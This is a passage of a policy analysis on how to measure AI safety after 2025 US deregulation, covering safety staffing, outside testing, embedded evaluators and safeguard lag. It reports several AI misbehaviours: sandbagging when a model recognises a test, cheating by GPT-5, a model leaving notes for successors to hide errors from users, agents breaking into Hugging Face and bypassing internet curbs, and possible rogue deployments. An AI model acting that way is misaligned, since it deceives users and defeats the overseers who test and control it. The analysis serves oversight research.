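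Coxon accused AI companies in general, which is at least as consistent with growing danger as with a decline at Anthropic. The accusation came during a year of rapid progress and shortly before Amodei called for a slowdown, so it is weak evidence about the effect of federal policy.

Counts of departures are also misleading when companies are growing. If 10% of safety staff leave every year, a team that grows from 100 to 150 will have 15 departures instead of 10. A better measure would compare the departure rate of safety staff with that of other technical staff at the same company. This would control for some causes that affect both groups, such as a strong job market or a rising share price.

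Closing a team is similarly ambiguous, because the company may have ended the work or may have moved the same people into the groups that build the models, where they might have more influence. To tell which, an observer would need to know where the staff went, how much compute they kept and whether they could still object to a release.

### What counts as safety work

All these measures depend on what counts as safety work, and people disagree about that. A developer could reasonably include research on loss of control, tests for biological weapons abilities, protection against model theft, filters for abusive content and customer privacy. The last two are worthwhile but have little to do with catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer moves 150 product engineers into a group responsible for security, reliability and privacy. Those who protect the model's parameters from theft may reduce catastrophic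 risk, but those who keep the service running probably do not. Counting all 150 as safety staff would make a routine reorganization look like a large increase in safety work.

The share of compute reported as safety work also depends on how projects are classified. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes counting any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Anthropic's published rule counts work as capabilities work when it advances both aims equally, so a project that was mainly about safety but also made the model somewhat better could presumably count as safety work. Dean and Larsen would count it as capabilities work. A developer could therefore honestly report two quite different shares for the same week, depending on which rule it used.

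Headcount has become harder to interpret because AI systems now do some of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives an example from safety research that Anthropic published in April 2026. Nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an open-ended problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing findings. They recovered 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, while two human researchers recovered 23% in a week.

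The comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because the agents worked 800 hours in total, roughly ten times the combined hours of two people in a normal week. But their compute cost only about $18,000. A developer that can buy useful safety research at that price might hire fewer people and still get more done, so a falling headcount would not necessarily be a bad sign.

AI also speeds up the research that makes models more capable. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a crude measure of progress, but a change that large makes it doubtful that an engineer in 2026 is comparable to one in 2024. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that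 evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. If safety research has not sped up as much, a constant number of safety staff would be falling behind.

AI may have raised the productivity of safety teams less than that of other teams. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest that safety research may be harder to automate because its results are harder to measure, especially if models hide their misbehavior. The April experiment had a clear score, which probably made it unusually suitable for agents. Chan and colleagues note that little is known about whether this difference in productivity exists.

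Staff surveys may also be inconclusive. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's survey on how employees used its models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticized the survey's sample size, framing and questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

### What developers would need to disclose

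Chan and colleagues consider headcount, the distribution of compute and the split of spending between labor and capital relatively easy for companies to track. Records of how researchers spend their time would take more work, but they would help with the problem of defining safety staff, since many people do some safety work without belonging to a safety team. To protect commercial secrets, governments could collect some of the data confidentially and publish industry-wide totals. These would show whether safety's share of resources was falling, but one reckless company could go unnoticed among several careful ones.

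Dean and Larsen make a more detailed proposal for compute. Each developer would log its computing jobs, classify them using both AI and human review, and publish the results, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the results. The developer would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects it had classified as not advancing capabilities, so that readers could judge whether the label was fair. Dean and Larsen want the figures included in documents where false statements have consequences, first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later in financial disclosures.

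This system was designed to verify a slowdown in capabilities research, and its designers estimate that additional safeguards could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That may be accurate enough for a category that takes up most of a developer's compute. But if the 6% means percentage points, the error would be as large as the entire safety share that Anthropic reported. Auditors would need to check safety projects separately and more closely.

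Gan cites a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that developers devote a minimum share of their compute to transparent safety research. Developers could meet the minimum by relabeling ordinary research as safety research, so the share could become a less reliable indicator once it was a target, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

Outside evaluators can help, but the public may see only part of what they find. Anthropic says it will let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor metrics such as its compute allocation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others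 go faster. That is a plausible reason to withhold research methods, but a much weaker reason to withhold the number of safety staff.

For judging the effect of the 2025 deregulation, the most useful disclosure would cover the past as well as the present:

- safety staff and all technical staff for each quarter since early 2024, using one definition throughout
- safety's share of research compute over the same period, with mixed projects listed separately
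- departures of safety staff and of other technical staff
- each release or training run that the developer delayed on safety grounds, with the person or body that made the decision.

Companies should be able to reconstruct the staff figures from payroll records, even if their old compute logs are too incomplete to classify. If two or three developers did this, their figures would provide a baseline from before January 2025, which Anthropic's data from one week in July cannot provide.

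## Outside testing before release

A developer that tests its own models decides how hard to look for dangerous abilities and how much to report. In pre-deployment testing, people from outside the company examine a model before its release. If the 2025 deregulation made developers or officials less careful, this testing should have become rarer or more superficial.

Formal access, by contrast, expanded. The federal government had testing agreements with two developers in 2024 and five by May 2026, and in June 2026 it held back two new models. But by that autumn its testing center had stopped publishing results, and the center's budget was still only about $10 million a year.

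### Six parts of access

"Access" can mean a few days with the public version of a chatbot or several months inside the company. It has at least six parts that an observer could measure separately:

- the share of frontier releases that outsiders tested
- the number of days they had before the release
- the depth of their access
- their independence from the developer
- their power to delay the release
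- whether they published what they found.

The share of frontier models that outsiders test before release depends on which models count as frontier models. If outsiders tested eight of the ten released in a year, the share is 80%, but a developer can raise it by declaring that an untested model is not a frontier model.

The depth of outside testing varies a great deal, depending on what testers can access. Through the public interface, they see roughly what a customer sees. A version without safeguards shows what the model could do for someone who stole it or got around its refusals. The model's reasoning, which is the text it generates before answering, can reveal cheating that isn't visible in the answer. Internal records such as training data and monitoring logs help testers judge whether the company would notice if the model misbehaved.

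Even testers with deep access may achieve little if they can neither delay a release nor publish their findings, because the developer can ignore them.

### Agreements and complaints in 2024 and 2025

The AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. They were voluntary and covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published reports on both. These tests are the closest thing to a pre-2025 baseline, although they cover only two developers and a few months.

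Complaints about rushed testing began soon after Biden's order ended. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, for both its own staff and outside testers. The article relied largely on unnamed people familiar with the tests. OpenAI replied that it had made the process more efficient, partly by automating it. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, said that month that it had been given relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3. METR's statement supports the complaint for one model, but it does not show that testing time fell from months to days across the company.

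Late system cards are easier to verify because the dates are public. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published its version of a system card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. In both cases the public had less information at release, but the lack of a card does not mean that nobody had tested the model.

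### Federal testing in 2026

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before and after release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings. The older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in force but had been renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. NIST did not explain what had changed. Meta was not among the five companies.

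CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on models that had not yet been released. This total does not show whether testing slowed in 2025, because it appears to include tests done after release, and NIST did not break it down by year or say how many models CAISI could have tested.

The June 2 executive order capped voluntary government access at 30 days but set no minimum, so a developer could offer two days or none without breaking any rule.

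Within weeks, officials went further than the order. The White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, according to Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, which draws on reports from several outlets. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer" and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. Officials were concerned about cyberattacks, as they had been when they blocked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 earlier in June. Anthropic was still discussing an export ban on Fable with the administration late that month. Legion, a legal technology company, sued the government over the restrictions.

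Hashim saw the holds as a licensing regime in practice, even though the order disclaimed mandatory licensing. He thought it was good that the government was acting at all, but criticized it for not defining a standard for a safe model. He also cited an Axios report that the delay of GPT-5.6 was partly meant to give officials time to finish their testing framework.

The administration completed the framework by early August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). More than a month later, it had not released the text (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Outsiders therefore lack the verifiable evidence that *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) calls for in place of trust in institutions. The arrangement's future is also uncertain because in November the White House replaced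 Sean Cairncross, the official who had implemented the June order (Hindustan Times, *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*).

### Two releases compared

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.6, which the government held in June 2026, show how differently the six parts can change. Because both models come from one developer, comparing them at least avoids differences between companies.

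METR tested GPT-5 before its release and used AI to review the model's reasoning. From this review, METR concluded that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, but it also found many cases of cheating, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" of questions meant to establish whether the test results could be misleading. METR does not accept payment for such work, but developers provide the access and model usage it needs, as METR's *Featured Research* discloses.

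In the table, 0 means absent, 1 partial and 2 strong. The scores are judgments and cover only METR's test of GPT-5 and the government's review of GPT-5.6.

| Part of access | GPT-5, 2025 | Score | GPT-5.6, 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested before release | Yes | 2 | Government review, with the extent of testing undisclosed | 1 |
| Days allowed | Several weeks | 1 | A hold of perhaps a few weeks | 1 |
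| Depth | Internal reasoning and OpenAI's answers to questions | 1 | Undisclosed | ? |
| Independence | Unpaid nonprofit that needs OpenAI's cooperation | 1 | Officials whom OpenAI did not choose | 2 |
| Power to delay | None | 0 | The White House told OpenAI to wait | 2 |
| Publication | Public report, which OpenAI reviewed and approved | 1 | No public findings from the government | 0 |

GPT-5 scores 6 in total, and GPT-5.6 scores between 6 and 8, depending on how deep the testing was, which is unknown. Despite the similar totals, the testing differed in important ways. The public could read the testers' findings in 2025, but the testers had no power to stop the release. Officials did have that power in 2026, but the public could not see what they found or how closely they had looked.

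### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that examining the finished model is not enough, because some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testers cannot examine by sending questions to a model.

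METR had already examined more than finished models. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to nonpublic information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment," in which agents run without human knowledge. This is good evidence that outside testing became deeper after 2025, at least for one tester.

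In September, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. By mid-October, Anthropic had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

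Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risk but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. The other evaluators' agreements give them less independence. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

METR's record suggests that it will publish criticism. In May, before it had this access, METR wrote that part of another Anthropic risk report did not "adequately" support its conclusion. For its heavily redacted November assessment, METR had at least secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material.

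OpenAI announced its program on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors:

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it |
| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the company's monitoring |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
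| Goodfire | Analysis of what happens inside models during training |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to send six people to OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. Apollo did not give a start date, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, so the signed agreements alone do not show that its team was at work by December.

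Altman had promised "employee-like access," and many safety researchers thought the program fell well short of it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with staff the company has not approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

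The restriction on conversations matters because employees often know which questions to ask. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further condition that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can still report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Mowshowitz welcomed the program and the choice of assessors but concluded that the program did not fulfill Altman's pledge, which seems fair. He thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work.

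None of the published terms gives an evaluator the power to delay a release. The developers also choose their evaluators and can presumably choose others next time. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

The companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are also planning a safety standards body without government oversight. If developers fund and govern that body themselves, its approval of a model will be worth less than an outsider's.

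### Budgets and staff

An agreement to test every model is of little use if the agency can afford to test only a few. Congress allocated $10 million to CAISI, according to a letter from House members that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. According to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, that is about one-eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, which would therefore be about $80 million.

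Other sources give slightly different figures for CAISI. A NIST budget presentation uses $11.0 million, and IFP, a think tank, puts the operating budget at $15 million. All of these are small compared with the spending of the companies whose models CAISI tests. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $10 million on computing and infrastructure about every five hours.

CAISI's budget does not appear to have fallen because of deregulation. In May 2025, shortly before the AI Safety Institute became CAISI, the law allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million a year on the institute, according to a coalition letter published by Public Knowledge (2025). Funding therefore stayed roughly level while the number of developers under agreement rose from two to five. NIST's plan for the 2027 fiscal year would raise CAISI's share to $28.0 million, if Congress provides the money. Representative Jay Obernolte,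 a Republican who wants to write the center into law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

Staff numbers are harder to compare. UK AISI has said it has more than 100 technical staff, but CAISI does not appear to publish a similar count. If a specialist cost $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 specialists and leave nothing for computing.

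CAISI has also had trouble keeping leaders. Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, was forced out after four days as director, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's leaders to report to it informally. Critics fear political interference with the center's findings, while others hope that closeness to the president will bring it more money.

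### When a model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it. Testers use a model's behavior in tests to predict its behavior in ordinary use, and the prediction fails if the model behaves differently once it recognizes the test. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave.

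Models' ability to recognize tests can create a false trend in the results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but never in a test it recognizes (the figures here are invented). If it recognizes 20% of tests, testers will measure a misbehavior rate of 8%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognizes 80% of tests, they will measure 2%, and the successor will look four times safer despite being just as unsafe in real use.

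Tests of dangerous abilities have a related weakness, because a model that recognizes the test may deliberately do badly. The developer might then conclude that the model was below a capability threshold and release it without the safeguard required at that threshold.

More days of testing do not solve this if the model can recognize the extra tests just as easily, but deeper testing can help. Testers who see the model's reasoning may find remarks about being in a test, which is partly why METR reviewed GPT-5's reasoning. This works only while the reasoning is readable and reflects what the model is doing. One of the four questions Apollo will study at OpenAI is whether reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. Testers can also examine earlier versions of the model and records of real use inside the company. UA.News reports OpenAI's finding that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began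 leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors from users. Someone testing only the finished model might have missed this.

A testing program that scores well on all six parts of access can therefore become less informative over time. A comparison between 2024 and 2026 would need to include how often models detected that they were being tested and how much their behavior changed when they did.

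### Whether testing declined

Supporters of the administration can point out that it kept the testing center, signed up three more developers and delayed releases using a power that Biden's order did not provide. These actions are hard to reconcile with the claim that deregulation simply ended outside scrutiny.

As critics point out, the new access is voluntary, which affects how long it will last. But the 2024 agreements were voluntary too, so the lack of a requirement is a weak argument that the 2025 steps made testing worse.

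A better argument is that the government may pay less attention to loss of control than it would have under the old policy, because NIST now describes the work as national security testing and the June framework is limited to cyber abilities. However, by autumn 2026 the center, renamed again as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had developed voluntary guidance on AI agents that bypass their operators' controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. That guidance is about handling such incidents, which is different from testing models for them before release.

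Critics also note that access widened only after new models had alarmed officials. Axios described the May agreements as a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach, and Anthropic's Mythos model helped prompt the June order. A government that had kept Biden's policy would probably have reacted to the same models, perhaps sooner. On that view, wider access was likely whether or not deregulation had raised the risk. If the probability of wider access was 80% if deregulation had raised the risk and 90% if it had not, the likelihood ratio is about 0.89, and someone who began with a 50% belief that it had raised the risk should move only to 47%.

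The end of publication is weak evidence in the opposite direction. The government's testers published their findings on two frontier models in 2024, and by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. But CAISI published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek after it was renamed in June 2025, so the 2025 steps did not end publication immediately. The move to classified testing or the loss of staff may better explain why publication ended.

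## Time from dangerous capability to safeguard

Testing reduces risk only if the developer acts on the results. Safeguard lag is the time between a model gaining a dangerous ability and the matching safeguard taking effect. If the 2025 deregulation made developers less careful, this lag should have grown, so an increase would suggest higher risk.

The public record is not sufficient to determine whether the time from dangerous capability to safeguard grew. Developers do not appear to have published the date on which any model gained a dangerous capability. The documented cases also begin in May 2025, so there is no baseline from before the policy change.

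### Four dates

Four dates matter for each model and each capability threshold:

- the capability date, when the model first has the dangerous ability
- the recognition date, when the developer concludes that the model has the ability, or that it cannot rule this out
- the safeguard date, when the matching safeguard is in force
- the release date, when people outside the company can use the model.

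Safeguard lag is the date a safeguard takes effect minus the date the model gains the dangerous capability. Suppose a model gains a dangerous capability on March 1, the developer discovers it on April 1, and the safeguard takes effect on April 21. The lag is 51 days, of which the developer spent 31 unaware of the problem and 20 fixing it. A developer that builds the safeguard in advance can have a zero or negative lag.

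In practice, nobody would know that the ability appeared on March 1. If the developer had also tested the model on February 1 and found nothing, it would know only that the ability appeared sometime in the next two months, so the lag would be between 20 and 79 days. More frequent tests would narrow the range.

Even that range assumes that the February test was good enough to find the ability. Testers can miss an ability if they give the model too little time or computing power. A model can also improve between tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

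The release date is the easiest starting point to observe, but danger can begin earlier. Someone could steal an unreleased model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could take harmful actions during training or testing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for their cyber abilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, requires safeguards against severe harm during development only for models at its higher threshold, Critical. These models need the safeguards even if OpenAI never plans to release them. A model at the lower threshold, High, needs security controls during development, but its safeguards against severe harm need only be ready by release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes these rules.

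### Cases since May 2025

The table gives the dates for five launches. "Missing" means that the developer does not appear to have published the date.

| Model and threshold | Capability date | Recognition date | Safeguard date | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, weapons of mass destruction | Missing, ability unconfirmed | Missing | May 2025 | May 2025 |
| ChatGPT agent, High in biology | Missing, ability unconfirmed | Missing | July 2025 | July 2025 |
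| GPT-5.3-Codex, High in cyber | Missing, ability unconfirmed | Missing | February 5, 2026 | February 5, 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Critical in cyber | Missing | August 7, 2026 ("cannot rule out"); September 1 (Critical) | Internal controls from August 7; release safeguards by September 3 | From September 3, 2026 |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, High in cyber and biology | Missing | Missing | September 22, 2026 | September 22, 2026 |

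For the first three launches, the developers applied stronger safeguards without establishing that the model needed them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft, before determining whether the model had reached the relevant threshold. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that Anthropic could not rule out that the model would help a novice terrorist build a weapon. Anthropic had judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, below the threshold but started preparing the safeguards anyway, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

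In the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI also predicted that its models would reach its High threshold for cyber capability "in the near future." It judged that the later GPT-5.2-Codex was still below the threshold, according to the *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card*. It then treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence that the model qualified. The new safeguards included monitors that sent high-risk requests to a less capable model, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*.

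This kind of preparation is good practice, and in some cases the safeguard may have arrived before the capability. But the figures make every developer's safeguards appear to be on time. A company that announces the threshold, the safeguard and the release on the same day appears to have no lag, even if its model had the capability for months before release.

Astra is the only case in the table with a separate recognition date. On August 7, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical abilities in the model. OpenAI released it 27 days later.

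Those 27 days are an imprecise measure of the safeguard lag. Astra may have had the ability for weeks before August 7, which would make the lag longer. But on the day of the announcement, OpenAI began pausing internal work that did not meet its stricter security requirements, so Astra was not running unprotected for the whole period. The most useful figure would be the number of days a model with the dangerous ability ran without the matching safeguard, which only OpenAI's internal records could provide.

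The table also leaves out developers that set no threshold. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the 12 published safety policies it examined in December 2025, but not in those of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA. The lag can't be measured for a developer without a threshold, so an industry average could exclude the least careful companies.

Grok 4 may be the closest documented case of a release without a comparable safeguard. The model exceeded xAI's draft cyber thresholds, which the company later dropped. Dropping them removed the standard for judging whether Grok 4's safeguards were strong enough, though it does not prove that the model lacked safeguards.

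For open-weight models, the lag may never end because users can remove the safeguards. UK AISI found that a recent open-weight model trailed the best closed ones in cyber abilities by four to seven months. Even a perfect safeguard on a closed model might therefore protect the public for less than a year.

### When the same lag becomes more dangerous

A developer might take three months to add a safeguard in both 2025 and 2026. If models were improving faster in 2026, their dangerous capabilities would grow more during that year's delay.

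UK AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long each task would take a human expert. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Growth during a safeguard lag is then:

growth = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

During a three-month lag between a dangerous capability and its safeguard, task length grows 1.30-fold if it doubles every 8 months and 1.56-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. To keep growth at 1.30-fold under the faster trend, a developer would have to cut the lag to about 54 days.

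Even if the doubling time stays constant, the same delay in adding safeguards allows a larger increase in the length of tasks AI can complete as models improve. UK AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete cyber tasks lasting 16 minutes. Under the faster trend, that would grow by 9 minutes in three months, to 25. Starting from 160 minutes, it would grow by 89. Nobody knows how much danger each extra minute adds, but longer tasks can presumably include more steps of a serious attack.

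The estimates are rough because UK AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest, and only six of the tasks take eight hours or more. But the faster trend does not depend on any single model. Leaving one out gives a doubling time of 4.1 to 5.0 months, which means 1.52-fold to 1.66-fold growth over three months. Two later models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends, although UK AISI does not know whether they mark a lasting acceleration.

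The tasks are also self-contained exercises that cover only some of the skills a real attacker needs, so a 1.56-fold increase in their length does not mean a 1.56-fold increase in the risk of catastrophe. Because progress would probably have been rapid under the old federal policy too, greater exposure during the lag does not by itself show that deregulation raised the risk.

### Developers write their own thresholds

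A developer can shorten safeguard lag without improving any safeguard, which is this indicator's main weakness. The developer can raise the capability threshold, or interpret the existing one more leniently, so that the model no longer counts as dangerous.

Astra shows how much room there is for interpretation. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches Critical in cyber if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

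According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra broke through a browser's defenses in 29 hours, but experts then found that the browser build lacked some of the usual protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it found and exploited a flaw in a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

The security company Irregular got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A less cautious developer could have cited this result, argued that one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems, and rated Astra only High. OpenAI deserves credit for taking the stricter reading, but the recognition date therefore depended on a judgment that another company, or OpenAI in another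 year, might have made differently.

Other frameworks leave developers at least as much discretion. Stelling and colleagues found that all 12 developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without tying them to a measurable condition.

Developers may also postpone defining the next threshold. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, its next level of protection, by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and announced that the model did not need ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that the company's policy did not publicly define ASL-4. This made the announcement hard for outsiders to check. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. That revision came before Trump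 returned to office, so the 2025 deregulation cannot have caused it.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly addresses this problem. The code, as quoted by METR, requires companies that sign it to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. The companies still write the definitions.

Developers sometimes have good reason to revise a threshold, since the early ones were partly guesswork. To measure a trend, outside experts could apply one set of thresholds, such as those in force in January 2025, to every later model. Developers could then improve their own rules without changing the standard outsiders use to judge them.

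### Anthropic's new policy and the actions of competitors

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to apply matching safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below it. If the company could not apply those safeguards, it had to pause. METR's December 2025 review counted Anthropic among the eight developers whose policies included conditions for halting development.

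Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. It relies more on published plans for safety work and on reports about the risks of Anthropic's models, and it drops the unconditional pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer stop for lack of adequate safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

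The old pledge limited the harm a long lag could do, because Anthropic could not keep making the model more capable while the safeguards were unfinished. The new policy allows Anthropic to keep improving the model during the lag, and the exception applies in a close race, when developers are most likely to rush and safeguards are most likely to be late.

The case for the change is that a pause by one careful company may achieve little. If Anthropic stopped while its competitors continued, companies that might have weaker safeguards would soon have the most capable models. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and no one will pause if they all do.

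Mengesha (2026) notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that Anthropic's policy already allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. He welcomes the openness of such a rule but classes it as a relaxation of commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure their risk relative to competitors' and warn that this could lower standards across the industry.

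There is a reasonable argument for clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards when a competitor releases a dangerous model without them. If anyone can already get dangerous help from the competitor's model, one more safeguard elsewhere prevents less harm. But these clauses also let the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. Suppose one company releases a dangerous model without a safeguard, a second relaxes its own safeguards in response, and a third cites both to justify doing the same. Protection has weakened across the industry, yet the second and third companies have kept every promise. Measuring the time from dangerous capability to safeguard could reveal this change, which a count of broken promises would miss.

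A federal minimum standard could have prevented Anthropic from rewriting its policy, but Biden's executive order did not contain one, so keeping the order would not by itself have stopped the change. The test reports the order required might have helped the government estimate when models reached dangerous capabilities.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers slowed down in 2026, although no federal law required them to. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each type of work before allowing that work to resume.

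On August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28, when new safety and security requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

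OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. It also admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered all training and other work in which models used tools. The pause therefore shows that OpenAI was willing to accept extra expense for safety, but also that some of its safeguards were late.

Anthropic made similar decisions six months after dropping its unconditional pledge. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

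OpenAI paused training again in September after an agent got around restrictions on internet access during a training run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI then shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

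The shelved release is better evidence of caution than the pauses that followed incidents, because OpenAI found the problem before the public could use the model and gave up a launch. A careful company would pause after an incident, but better safeguards might have prevented it. A simple count of pauses could therefore rise either because developers had become more careful or because their safeguards had failed more often.

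### Safeguards that are announced and safeguards that work

The safeguard date is also uncertain. Developers usually report when they turned a safeguard on, which doesn't prove that it prevented any misuse.

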